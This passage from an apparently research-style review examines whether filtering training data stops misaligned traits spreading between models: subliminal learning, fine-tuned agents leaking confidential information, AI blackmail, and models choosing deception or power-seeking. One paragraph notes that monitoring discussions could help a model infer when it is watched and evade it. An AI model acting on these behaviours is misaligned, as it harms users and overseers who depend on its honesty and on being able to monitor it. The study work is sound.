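| Deleted | Gemini's answers | 4 | 98% |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | −2 | 12% |
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | 2 | 88% |

Deleting answers removes the strongest evidence for the trait but leaves plenty of weak evidence, while replacing them adds evidence against it. Real training is more complicated, and the team doesn't know which features of the remaining answers pass on the trait. They may be mild versions of the behaviour that a filter can't detect, or signs of a character that would also behave this way. For blackmail, the team suspects that the student model learns Gemini's general readiness to play a role, which then leads to blackmail.

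Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found a similar effect in training data for agents. Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an AI using software tools, some of which included harmful actions such as slowing down another program without permission. After fine-tuning on these records, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model leaked confidential information in 24.9% of test runs, up from 4.6%. When Gemini deleted every harmful action from the records before fine-tuning, the rate was 24.6%.

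Records that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start led to a lower leak rate, 15.5%, and harmless records by Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to 11.0%. So about half of the increase was unrelated to harmful actions, and the rest remained after those actions were removed. Dixit suggests that the choice or order of the tools may pass on the tendency, but didn't test this. The leak rates come from a single test scenario, and different wording might change them.

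Removing individual tokens doesn't obviously help. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) planted unwanted traits in fine-tuning data and tested several ways to keep a model from learning them. Token filtering was less reliable than the other methods for broad, diffuse traits.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a trait passes between models through data that has no apparent connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, even though its fine-tuning data contained nothing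 for a content filter to find.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by a shared initialisation, meaning that teacher and student start from the same parameters. Let both start at *θ*₀, and let the teacher's training move it a small distance to *θ*₀ + *Δ*. Let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs on the number lists change when each parameter changes. The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about *JΔ*. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student by *s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*, where *η* is the step size, so

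*s* · *Δ* = *η*‖*JΔ*‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, whatever the training data are about. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models.

Later work has shown that a shared start helps but is not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with small Pythia models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students acquired a stronger preference than any control model had, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different initialisations and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Pairs of the same model had no consistent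 advantage in another form of training, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instruction as in training, but in at most about 13% when it had none. The effect disappeared when they updated all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer after updating all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model. Most of these experiments involve a preference for an animal, so it isn't clear how readily more serious dispositions would pass between models this way.

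Google DeepMind counted its own results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initialisations, but the findings of Tang and colleagues weaken that argument. Whatever the mechanism, these experiments matter for developers who use models to write training text, including documents meant to teach good values. A new model that starts from fresh random parameters doesn't share its predecessor's initialisation, but a base model fine-tuned on text from another copy of itself meets the original condition of a shared initialisation. Checking the text for objectionable content is then not enough, and the developer also needs to know how the model that wrote it behaves. This is an argument for choosing the source first when the text is machine-written. In Dixit's experiment, changing the instructions or the model that wrote the records reduced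 leaks, while cleaning the records did not.

Careful reading can also miss effects that don't depend on hidden signals from a teacher model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of ordinary-looking fine-tuning datasets that change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 63% of cases, machine-learning researchers who read a sample correctly picked out a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86% of cases, so automated checks might catch more. The team searched for such datasets deliberately, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. But the paper also cites one that arose by accident, a dataset for teaching business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

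These findings concern fine-tuning, where the base model may already be capable of the trait and the examples may only draw it out. They don't show that a filter would fail if it removed the relevant text before a model learned from it.

### Counter-evidence from text about AI

When Tice and colleagues filtered most discussion of AI out of the pretraining text, their base model's misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. Under the hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering should have made little difference, because a tendency to deceive or seek power should not require precise knowledge.

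Ignorance can't fully explain the result. The questions had two options, so guessing would have moved the misaligned share towards 50%, but it moved further away. Ignorance might still explain part of the result, since the filtered model answered personality tests more randomly than the unfiltered one.

The benefit shrank after post-training but did not disappear. Depending on the standing instruction, the filtered model's rate of misaligned choices was 4 to 10 percentage points lower than the unfiltered model's, and 5 to 13 points lower on the held-out scenarios. When the instruction described the model only as an AI assistant, for example, the rates on the held-out scenarios were 26% for the filtered model and 39% for the unfiltered one.

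The hypothesis therefore seems too broad. Whether filtering removes a behaviour may depend on whether a model can still learn it from the rest of the corpus once the obvious examples are gone, rather than on whether it counts as knowledge or disposition. Expectations about how an AI treats its developers come largely from text about AI, which a blocklist can find. But the filtered corpus still contained many examples of people who lie to their employers or cling to power, and a model could transfer their behaviour to an AI, which would explain the misaligned choices that remained.

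By this reasoning, a disposition is most likely to depend on specific documents when it belongs to an unusual role or an invented set of rules. The trading charter that Baines and colleagues invented is an extreme case, because no other text could have taught a model its clauses. Some behaviours need technical knowledge to succeed. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when developers are watching. Filtering those discussions might make evasion harder without changing the model's inclination to evade. Contempt, flattery and compliance have so many sources in ordinary writing that filtering can probably make them less frequent but not remove them.

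### An experiment to decide it

Researchers could adapt the relearning tests used for knowledge to test dispositions. They would start with two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text discussed AI, and give both the same post-training. They would then train separate copies of each model on three kinds of text and measure misaligned choices again.

| Further training | Likely explanation if the filtered model's misaligned choices return |
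|---|---|
| Harmless text unrelated to AI | The model had the disposition all along |
| Factual text about AI, without examples of misbehaviour | The model had lacked knowledge of the subject, not the disposition |
| Examples of AI systems misbehaving | The disposition depends on such examples |

The last kind of training would eventually change almost any model, so the researchers should compare how many examples each one needs. If the filtered model needs *n*_f examples to reach a chosen rate of misaligned choices and the unfiltered model needs *n*_u, a ratio *n*_f / *n*_u close to 1 would mean that filtering had little lasting benefit. The chosen rate should be higher than both models' starting rates, so that both need some training to reach it. Repeating the procedure with contempt for a group of people, and again with a body of technical facts, would show whether misaligned choices behave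 more like a diffuse disposition or like knowledge.

Some of this evidence may already exist. Tice and colleagues report that tendencies from pretraining persisted through one kind of harmless further training. They also found that documents about well-behaved AI gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave more widely. Each of their pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so repeating them from several random starting points would be expensive. The further training would cost much less, and other researchers could start from the models Tice and colleagues have released.
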